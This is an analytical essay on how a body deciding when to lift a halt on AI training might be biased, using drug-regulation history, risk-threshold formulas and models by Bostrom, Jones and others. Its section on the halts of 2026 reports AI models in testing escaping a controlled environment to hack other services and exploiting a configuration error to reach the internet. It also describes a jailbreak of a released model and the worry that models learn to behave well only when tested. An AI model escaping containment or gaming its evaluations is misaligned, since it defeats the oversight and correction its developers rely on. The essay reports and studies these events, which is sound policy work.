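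Wherever the activity resumed in these eight cases, it did so under new restrictions: a warning, a patient register, extra training, a shorter exclusion, or a review of each experiment. Officials could say they had replaced the ban with something safer, which is easier to defend than saying the ban was no longer necessary. Such restrictions require that the activity can be run on a limited scale or under close watch, and they work best when officials can tighten them again, as the FDA did with the vaccine.

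Evidence from other countries also helped. The United States could relax its blood rule partly because Australia had relaxed its own first. Without the Australian figures, the American committee would have had little evidence except the records of men who broke the rule. British approvals had similarly helped Wardell judge the American drug lag.

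## Would the same bias hold for a body deciding when AI training resumes?

In a worldwide AI halt, every country able to train the largest AI systems would have stopped. There would be no equivalent of Britain or Australia, a country that had carried on and could be used to show what benefits the others were missing or what harms they had escaped. This strengthens the first step in the critics' argument, that the victims of a wrongful delay are harder to see than the victims of a wrongful approval. Other features of an AI halt weaken the argument, and for the worst dangers the bias could even be reversed.

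### Who would see the losses

The maker of a drug under review has trial results and can say roughly how many patients it would help. A halt on training stops people from making the AI system, so nobody would have a product or trial results as evidence of its benefits. The closest parallel in drug regulation is Peltzman's missing formulas, which he could estimate only by modelling what companies would have done without the 1962 law.

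Deaths during a halt would be easy to count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day and hopes that superintelligence could prevent a great many of them. But no family could know whether a system that nobody had built would have saved their relative. If the halt ended and cures quickly followed, people could estimate how many deaths ending it earlier would have prevented, but the estimate would come too late to influence the officials who had prolonged the halt.

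A halt in one country is different, because progress abroad would soon draw attention to what the country was giving up. The American government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and within three weeks critics were arguing that Chinese developers were gaining valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

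Even so, learning from another country's decision to go ahead would be riskier for AI than it was for drugs. When Britain approved a medicine early, only people in Britain took the risk, and American regulators could learn from the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that harm from advanced AI could spread from country to country, which makes common rules far more important than they are for medicines. If one country went ahead with a dangerous system, the others would gain evidence but might also be harmed.

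### Who would complain

AI companies, their investors and any government counting on AI for growth or military strength would notice a halt at once and complain. Patients with an obscure disease and no association have no such advocates. In the threshold formula, complaints raise b, the share of the lost benefit that the official feels, and so move her threshold closer to society's.

Drug companies also know what they are losing, but they mostly keep quiet for fear of the agency that will judge their next product. Anthropic, by contrast, responded publicly on the day the order arrived in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the security flaws at issue as minor and said that other companies' models could find them too. But a permanent body that decides when training resumes might have more power over the companies than one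 surprise order did. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a firm with a stream of future products has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator that must approve them. AI companies that had to ask the same body for permission every year might become as quiet as drug companies.

The complaints would also reflect the companies' losses, which aren't the same as society's. Suppose, as before, that the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, so society's approval threshold is 9.1%. Suppose also that industry pressure makes the official feel half the benefit (b = 0.5), and that she feels only a fifth of the harm (a = 0.2) because she expects to have left office before any appears. Her threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%, so she would lift the halt too early. Leaver's work on electricity regulators suggests the same thing, since officials in her model lean toward whoever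 can expose their mistakes.

How long the companies would keep up the pressure depends on what the halt covers. If it stops only the training of new systems, they can keep selling their existing ones. Customers with a good AI system might then stop pressing for a better one, like the patients in Carpenter's model who already have a satisfactory drug. The company with the best existing system might come to favor a rule that stopped its rivals from building a better one.

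Some industries would want the halt to continue because AI threatened their business. Dean Ball raised this objection to Max Tegmark's proposed "FDA for AI". Tegmark's proposal deals with the bias of AI companies by having independent experts judge their products, but it does little about Ball's worry, because those experts would still hear from everyone whose work the new system might replace. If Ball is right, a body deciding when training resumes could refuse too often even if none of its members feared blame. Tegmark could fairly answer that those people have a legitimate interest in the decision. Their losses should count too, though some would be matched by other people's gains.

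Visible losers may not be enough in any case, as the long shutdown of Japan's reactors showed.

### Blame after a catastrophe

After human extinction, nobody would be left to hold officials responsible. This matters because the third link in the argument, that officials make decisions to avoid blame, has so far involved harms that leave many people alive to blame them.

The threshold formula assumes that an official feels a fixed share a of the harm, however large. That may be roughly right for a drug that injures ten people or ten thousand, but it fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The official would lose her own life and her family, and she may dread that more than any investigation, but her dread does not keep growing with the number of strangers who would also die. Her felt harm therefore has a maximum, K.

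Let K be 20, which is twice what she would feel after an ordinary accident with H = 10. As in the earlier example, let B = 1, b = 0.1 and, for any harm below the maximum, a = 1. For the ordinary accident her threshold is 1% and society's is 9.1%, so she is about nine times too strict. Now take a catastrophe with H = 10,000. Society's threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Hers is

0.1 / (0.1 + 20), or about 0.5%.

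She would accept fifty times the risk that society would. Her character and incentives are the same in both cases. She now feels a share K/H of the harm, and she becomes too lenient once that share falls below b, which happens here when H exceeds 200. The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. Counting the people who would have been born later would make it much larger and widen the gap.

Most decisions to restart training would involve both dangers at once. The table compares two invented proposals.

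| | Proposal A: a new model for public use | Proposal B: a secret model that does AI research inside one company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an embarrassing accident (H = 10) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction (H = 10,000) | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Expected value to society | +0.25 | −9.06 |
| Expected value to the official | −0.41 | +0.03 |

The official refuses A, which is worth having, and permits B, which is disastrous on average. Her reason is that A would put a fallible product in front of millions of people and reporters, while few people would notice if B went slightly wrong. A resumption body concerned mainly with its reputation might guard well against scandals but poorly against the danger that led governments to create it.

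This result depends on the two dangers being separate, and they may often go together. An AI system that breaks out of a test environment embarrasses its maker, but it also shows the kind of behavior that makes people worry about extinction. If most dangerous systems misbehave in small ways first, a body averse to small accidents will also prevent some large ones. It would not be protected against a system that could behave well until it no longer had to.

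Legislators and campaigners who fear extinction can also blame the body in advance for taking the risk, much as AIDS activists attacked the FDA over drugs it had not yet refused. Some members would presumably care about extinction whatever anyone said about them. The FDA's record suggests that convictions influence officials at least as much as blame does, so the choice of members could matter more than the size of K.

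### What the body could learn

Officials lift bans more readily when they can check that a definite problem has gone. Matthew Barnett, who opposed an indefinite pause in a 2023 essay, saw no way to "prove" in a strict sense that a new AI system is safe. Many people worry mainly that an AI might hide its intentions even from researchers who examine it closely. Barnett argued that unless researchers become far better at reading what goes on inside these systems, companies would not meet a demand for proof within six months, and he doubted they would do so within decades, or possibly centuries.

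When the possible harm is very large, the threshold formula requires evidence that falls short of proof but is almost as hard to supply. In the earlier table, where the odds of harm begin even and halve each year, an unbiased official gave permission after four years. With H = 10,000, she would need fourteen. A long wait is therefore not by itself a sign of blame asymmetry, and for more than a decade an outsider might struggle to tell a biased body from a careful one.

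Carpenter and Ezell explain why evidence about AI differs in kind from evidence about drugs. The FDA regulates a molecule, which stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. It knows most of the injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them in large groups of patients. It also knows who is running trials, because companies must register a drug before testing it on people. None of these conditions holds reliably for frontier AI. Developers can change a model's behaviour after testing by training it a little further or by building other software around it, so results for one version may not apply to the next. The company that deploys a model may not have made it, and may know much less about it than the developer does.

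The tests themselves have gaps. Companies often use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into doing something harmful, but testers can look only for failures that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of American mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach a model to behave well whenever it is being tested. Nobody can yet assign a probability to many of the possible harms.

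This last problem undermines Carpenter's model of a learning regulator, which assumes that the agency knows how noisy its trials are. A resumption body would have to guess how noisy its tests were. Two members could reasonably disagree about whether the same clean test meant much, and the one who wanted to keep waiting could easily defend her view.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs that a catastrophe is likely, and that both could become smaller. The law of 1906 gave the American government no power to refuse ordinary drugs, and its present system took most of a century to develop. Training a large model uses so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't by itself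 justify the strictest possible response.

A halt on training may also stop the work that would show whether training is safe. In Bostrom's model, until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that safety research would then progress very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, before returning to something like its earlier pace. If the halt began before artificial general intelligence existed, the body would learn relatively little while it waited. Bostrom has no measurements to support these rates, but it is plausible that engineers learn more by studying a real system than by trying to predict how it will behave.

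Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They explain how they think a ban should end in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humanity will have to get the step to superintelligence right on the first try, so the usual scientific method of trial and error will not work. They also expect that researchers studying today's language models would learn to build much more efficient AI well before they learned to make it safe. On this view, the halt is meant partly to prevent some experiments, and the evidence that would justify ending it has to come from other sources.

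Unused computing power could make the decision to resume training harder every year. If companies cannot train larger models while chips keep improving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, the first training runs after a halt could produce a sudden jump in ability. This problem is known as a compute overhang. Barnett cited a historical halving in the price of computation every two to three years, and an estimate from image recognition that the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, the same money would buy roughly 400 times as much effective training after a five-year halt. That is probably too high, since better methods come partly from the large experiments that the halt would forbid. If the computation needed halved only every three years, the same money would buy about 13 times as much.

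In the threshold formula, an overhang means that p can rise while the body waits. An official who found restarting too risky in the first year would find it riskier in the fifth, even if safety research had made some progress. Barnett expected that a society that foresaw the jump might keep extending the halt or lift it only very slowly. Lifting it slowly might be adequate, because the body could raise the training limit in small steps, each using up part of the overhang, but it would still have to be willing to take the first step.

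### How long a halt might last

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI indefinitely. He meant legal restrictions, not necessarily permanent, that have no fixed and predictable end and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation.

He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology openly out of a general fear of it, as many have banned human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it. His example was Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium. Or they could set safety rules so strict that they amount to a ban. He pointed to American nuclear power, where companies may legally expand but capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

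His range is wide, and it is one person's judgment from 2023. It also covers more than blame asymmetry. Legislators and voters would impose an open ban, so expert timidity would not be the cause. A resumption body would matter mainly to an extended pause. The German example is a poor guide to that because politicians made the decision there. Very strict safety rules come closest to the critics' picture of the FDA. His definition also doesn't depend on whether the delay would be a mistake.

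Bostrom compares pauses by who imposes them. In the first case, the leading company slows down and uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause ends when a competitor catches up, though a strong enough case for caution might persuade the competitor to stop too. In early 2026 Bostrom thought any lead was a matter of months, which leaves little time for such a pause.

A government moratorium can last longer, and he sees a greater risk that it will outlast its purpose. He thinks the risk is lower if officials adopt it for practical, technical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement that has made superintelligence itself shameful. That distinction fits past halts fairly well. For example, regulators grounded the 737 MAX for technical reasons, not because they opposed aircraft.

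In this respect, he worries most about an international prohibition. If it were tightly enforced, development could not continue anywhere, so the ban could become permanent. Without tight enforcement, development would move to secret programmes or to the least cooperative states. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which, say, the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

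Bostrom explains in a footnote how such a body could postpone forever without anyone intending it. People often treat an unpleasant experience as far worse if it happens now than if it happens later. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water still hesitates at the edge, and would hesitate again a minute later. Officials might likewise put off launching superintelligence when the date arrived, and do the same at each new date.

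Bostrom's other mechanism works even if everyone is consistent. If the people who decide are always healthy and not very old, each of them would personally do best to wait a few decades. By then, new people of the same kind will have replaced them, and they will also do best to wait. This resembles the earlier example of officials who each renew a ban for one more term, except that nobody in his version fears blame, so protecting a resumption body from criticism would not solve the problem. He offers both mechanisms as theoretical possibilities and thinks competition between several actors would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about cases where one actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over the timing.

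However, states can leave an international halt, which is the main reason to doubt that it would last too long. Barnett compared the problem with tax havens, which survive despite many efforts to stop them because each gains by breaking ranks. A country that resumed training alone might gain far more than any tax haven does. He concluded that only a world government, or something like a global police state, could plausibly sustain a halt for more than a few decades. This is compatible with his forecast, which concerned a delay of ten years or more. But it means that the danger of a permanent halt and the danger of a collapsing one both depend on how well governments can enforce it.

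If the members of a resumption body know that a major power will leave the halt after another two years, they can no longer preserve it by refusing to let training resume, and they may prefer an orderly restart to a race. But how long a state will wait is not evidence of whether training has become safe. When the moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, no committee had found the tests harmless.

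Some supporters of a pause reply to Barnett that a global halt would end once there was a global consensus that AI could proceed safely, a condition much like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. This reply is partly persuasive, because a scientist outside the resumption body has less to fear from speaking up than an official has from signing an order, and rival governments that all wanted the benefits would have good reason to listen. But scientists need evidence to reach a consensus. Biologists came to agree about recombinant DNA after years of careful experiments had caused no disaster. If the halt prevents the corresponding experiments in AI, opinion may stay divided, and a rule that requires consensus would let the doubters keep the halt in place.

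Yudkowsky and Soares reject a permanent ban, but they would not regard several decades of refusal as a failure. They think a permanent ban probably could not last and might require draconian control of what people think and do, and that humanity's descendants ought to be free to explore the stars. They want enough time for biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent, until there are researchers who would almost never fool themselves about whether a project will work. This condition for resuming is unusual because it depends on the researchers rather than the machine, and they set no date or test score for it. A body that accepted their reasoning would refuse every application for a generation and would be right to do so by its own standards. Bostrom, whose calculations usually favour much shorter waits, would object that many people had died during the delay.

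### The halts of 2026

No government appears to have imposed a general AI halt by mid-November 2026, but several narrower stops had begun and ended, most of them OpenAI's own.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each type of work separately and restarted some of it under new controls.

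OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so partly because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while the company continued smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

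OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also spoke at a briefing about preparing for similar advances outside the company. This was close to Bostrom's picture of a leading company that gives up some of its advantage while watching its rivals.

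The precautions did not stop a model in training from using a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It restarted both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

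During those days OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After the July attack the company had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it trusts its safeguards, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

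The September pause could end quickly because it had a condition that engineers could work on. OpenAI had to make escape much harder, not show that its models would never try it, and it could test this with the models it already had. A resumption body that asked whether a company could contain a system would probably decide sooner than one that asked whether the system was safe, although containment may not be enough for a superintelligence.

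OpenAI itself wants the standard to rise. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. An outside body that insisted on that rigour might therefore have refused the October restart.

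It is harder to say whether OpenAI restarted at the right times. The September escape suggests it had resumed some work in August before its defences were ready. Outsiders had also not fully checked the later repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified this.

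OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, treats both that decision and the training pauses as ways of pacing development, and says that internal and board committees review such decisions. The company loses money and ground to competitors every week it waits, but it would also take much of the blame for another attack. Both a and b are therefore high for OpenAI, and b may well be higher. We can infer little from its short pauses about a body of officials who would lose nothing by waiting.

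An outside authority did make the decision in the case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June together with a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic received an order signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model without an export licence. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. The order gave no details of the security concern. NDTV Profit reported that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government about a way round Fable's safeguards.

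The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter referred to a review, by the department's export-control bureau, of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. He said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations, some of which had regained access a week earlier.

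So an official who could have kept a ban in place ended it after 18 days, although he could have expected blame if someone had then misused the model. The losses from the ban were easy to see. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic had objected to one "narrow potential jailbreak" being grounds for recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its co-founder Tom Brown reportedly led the negotiations with the administration, and the critics who worried about China gave the government its own reason to hurry.

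The case still differs from a decision to resume training. The order restricted the use of finished models, not training. Lutnick is a politician, and his government was already in court with Anthropic over the Defense Secretary's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so the ban and its end may not have depended on technical evidence. Ending the ban was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic runs the models on computers that it or its partners control and could switch them off again within hours if the department changed its mind. Neither side has explained what technical changes, if any, satisfied the department, so outsiders cannot judge whether 18 days was too long or too short.

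## When would keeping an AI halt in place be a mistake?

Anyone who calls a resumption body too cautious needs some idea of how cautious it should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo could work that out for drugs because approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one both harm patients' health, and medical records show roughly how much.

Nobody has such records for superintelligence. Estimates of the chance that it would kill everyone run from almost nothing to near certainty, and no trial can measure that risk by counting deaths. Experts disagreed about the risk of extinction even before AI dominated the subject. A British government review of climate economics in 2006 assumed a risk of 0.1% a year from all causes, or about 9.5% over a century, while an informal poll of academic experts in 2008 gave a median of 19% by 2100. The harm might also be irreversible, in which case the body could not withdraw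 a bad approval as the FDA can. The benefits are forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

People also disagree about how much the lives of possible future people should count, a moral question that drug regulators can mostly ignore. A drug helps or hurts people who are alive now or soon will be, while extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later.

### Risky surgery

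Bostrom counts only people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill the patient but is the only chance of avoiding an otherwise certain death. He asks when to launch superintelligence, which might happen years after a halt ended, but the same considerations apply to deciding when to resume training.

His simplest model offers only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everybody's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

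(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97.1%.

This is the approval threshold, B / (B + H), with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a harm of 40 lost years. In an earlier example, where extinction was 10,000 times as bad as the benefit was good, the same formula gave a threshold of 0.01%. The thresholds differ only because the values of B and H differ.

Bostrom also gives a version that allows for the quality of life:

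x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The tolerable risk rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the tolerable risk would be 33.3%, which is still far more than most people would accept from a new technology.

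### Waiting while people die

Few people propose a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m₀. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years of life, where r = −ln(1 − g). The first term is the life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

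t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or today if that comes out negative.

Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Above that level, another year of research prevents more expected loss than the year's deaths cause, and below it, less. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is 18.6%, which the risk reaches in about eight months.

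The table shows some of the best delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

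Long waits are best when the risk starts very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the risk quickly, it is soon low enough to launch. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, people die during the wait and nothing is gained, so it is best to launch at once unless the risk is above 97%, in which case it is best never to launch.

Other assumptions about value change the dates. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the centuries of life that superintelligence could bring lose most of their value, and the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the same discount turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the 2.6-year wait becomes an immediate launch. If people also value extra years less the more of them they already have, that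 immediate launch becomes a wait of about a year.

The short delays depend heavily on another assumption, that people die at a constant 2.5% a year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most living people are far from old age. The early years of a delay would therefore cause about a third of the deaths that the model attributes to them. With actual death rates, rising slowly as today's population ages, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is around ten years instead of eight months. So even on Bostrom's own moral terms, a halt of several years could be right at a risk that many researchers would call moderate.

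The average also obscures a conflict of interest between people with different life expectancies. With the same risk and rate of research, Bostrom's formula implies that an immediate launch is best for someone who expects to live ten more years, and that this would hold at any risk up to about 48%. For someone who expects to live sixty more years, the best wait is about four years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

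### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom quantifies the burst of safety research he expects once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI is five years away, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 5.7 years if it is 99%. If the decision-maker can also make AGI arrive sooner, doing so is often best. Before AGI exists, the risk in this example falls by only 5% a year, so a halt that begins then would reduce the risk much more slowly than one that begins just after AGI arrives.

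Bostrom also adds safety tests. The chance that a system fails a test equals its actual risk at that moment, so tests expose terrible systems fairly well but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With tests, the best plan changes from a fixed date to a rule to launch if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one scenario this lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. He points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change the decision, so a body too frightened to act on a good result would get little from them.

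His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before using it fully. He does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, and he says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because real pauses can go wrong in many ways that his models leave out. He also leaves out future generations, and warns that finding the best date all things considered would require including them.

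### Objections to the surgery

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls that last disclaimer a "deniability clause". If readers object that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, particularly when powerful people may take it literally and the other calculation may come too late.

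His second complaint is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he concludes that it roughly cancels out, because the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. That argument covers only people who are alive now, and Häggström himself cares about people who have not been born.

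He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. This demand is about who decides, so no change to the formula could satisfy it. The Statement on Superintelligence includes a similar condition, strong public buy-in. People who are old or ill could reply that nobody asked for their consent to the halt either.

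Readers of the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper raised many of the same points. Some said that the moral assumption determines the answer before any mathematics is done. Others said that he had ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, or had not estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but that it may be one part of a sensible view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments already care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in thousands of years. One critic answered that governments also plan to keep nuclear waste contained for centuries. Bostrom agreed that real progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but he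 thought medical progress so far had been slow.

One reader recalculated the waits assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, this lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%. Each new calculation starts from a lower risk, so the model would not recommend the same delay every year and postpone the launch forever, as the same reader feared it would. If the risk stopped falling, the formula would call for an immediate launch at any risk below 97%.

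This reader also proposed a different bargain, which would kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is worth as much as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everybody would find the bargain monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a technology go ahead. The reader thought the launch was, if anything, worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have descendants.

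### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a well-known argument of this kind. He held that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Bostrom applied this to technology in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, enormous numbers of people could live good lives there, and every year's delay loses many of those possible lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than hurrying, because extinction would lose the whole future and not just a tiny fraction of it. The galaxies will last for billions of years, and the delays that people can influence are likely to last years or decades. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million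 years.

Häggström quotes an even stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. That follows if humanity could expect 10¹⁶ future lives without an existential catastrophe, roughly a billion people at a time on Earth for a billion years.

The 2003 essay and the 2026 paper are consistent. The essay already observed that someone who cares mainly about existing people has much more reason to want speed, since those people must live long enough to benefit. But a resumption body guided by the essay could consider it an easy decision to keep a halt in place until everyone now alive had died.

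This standard has critics too. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues for giving great weight to the far future, discusses two familiar worries. One is cluelessness, the difficulty of knowing how our actions will affect people in the distant future. The other is fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh everything else. A body that reasoned this way could always find some small remaining risk to justify extending the halt by another decade. Some philosophers also deny that failing to create a happy person harms anyone, so they would not count most of the astronomical waste as a loss.

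### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his main example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The society can switch the AI off at any time and keep its gains. Jones leaves out life in other galaxies and, at first, longer lifespans.

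Jones's rule is to stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here that ratio is 10. He starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another purchase. When to stop therefore depends on how quickly extra money loses its value.

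| How extra consumption loses value | Years of running AI | Rise in living standards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling is worth the same) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (each doubling is worth half the last) | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio would be 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on.

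In this model the correct policy ends with a permanent halt, not from fear of blame but because a rich society has little to gain from more consumption. But when Jones also lets AI save lives by halving the ordinary death rate, people will accept a one-time extinction risk of roughly 25% to 30%, even if extra money does little for them. Saving lives, unlike extra money, doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. The case for a long halt is therefore much stronger if AI mainly increases consumption than if it provides cures.

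### One risk estimate, two verdicts

Suppose a resumption body agrees unanimously that launching superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that research lowers this risk by a tenth each year. The body still has to decide whose interests to consider when choosing whether to lift the halt.

The body can use Bostrom's formula if it cares only about existing people, or the same reasoning with a different loss from waiting if it cares about all future generations. Based on the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. Waiting also exposes humanity to other extinction risks, such as engineered plagues, that a successful superintelligence might prevent. The table assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent all of these other risks.

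| Whose interests count | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, on Bostrom's basic assumptions | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Existing people, with a 3% yearly discount | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| Existing people, with actual death rates | About 7% | About 10 years |
| All generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |
| All generations, with no other risk of extinction | About 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

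After three years the risk is 14.6%. A body that correctly applied either of the first two standards would have lifted the halt by then, while one that correctly applied the standard counting all generations would keep it for decades longer on the same evidence.

How long to wait depends on more than the moral standard. If other dangers threatened extinction at 1% a year, a body that counted all generations would wait only about eight years, because delay would itself endanger posterity. The two standards disagree more if the halt slows safety research. If the risk from AI fell by only 1% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula would be to launch immediately, while a body that counted all generations and faced a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes would wait about 79 years.

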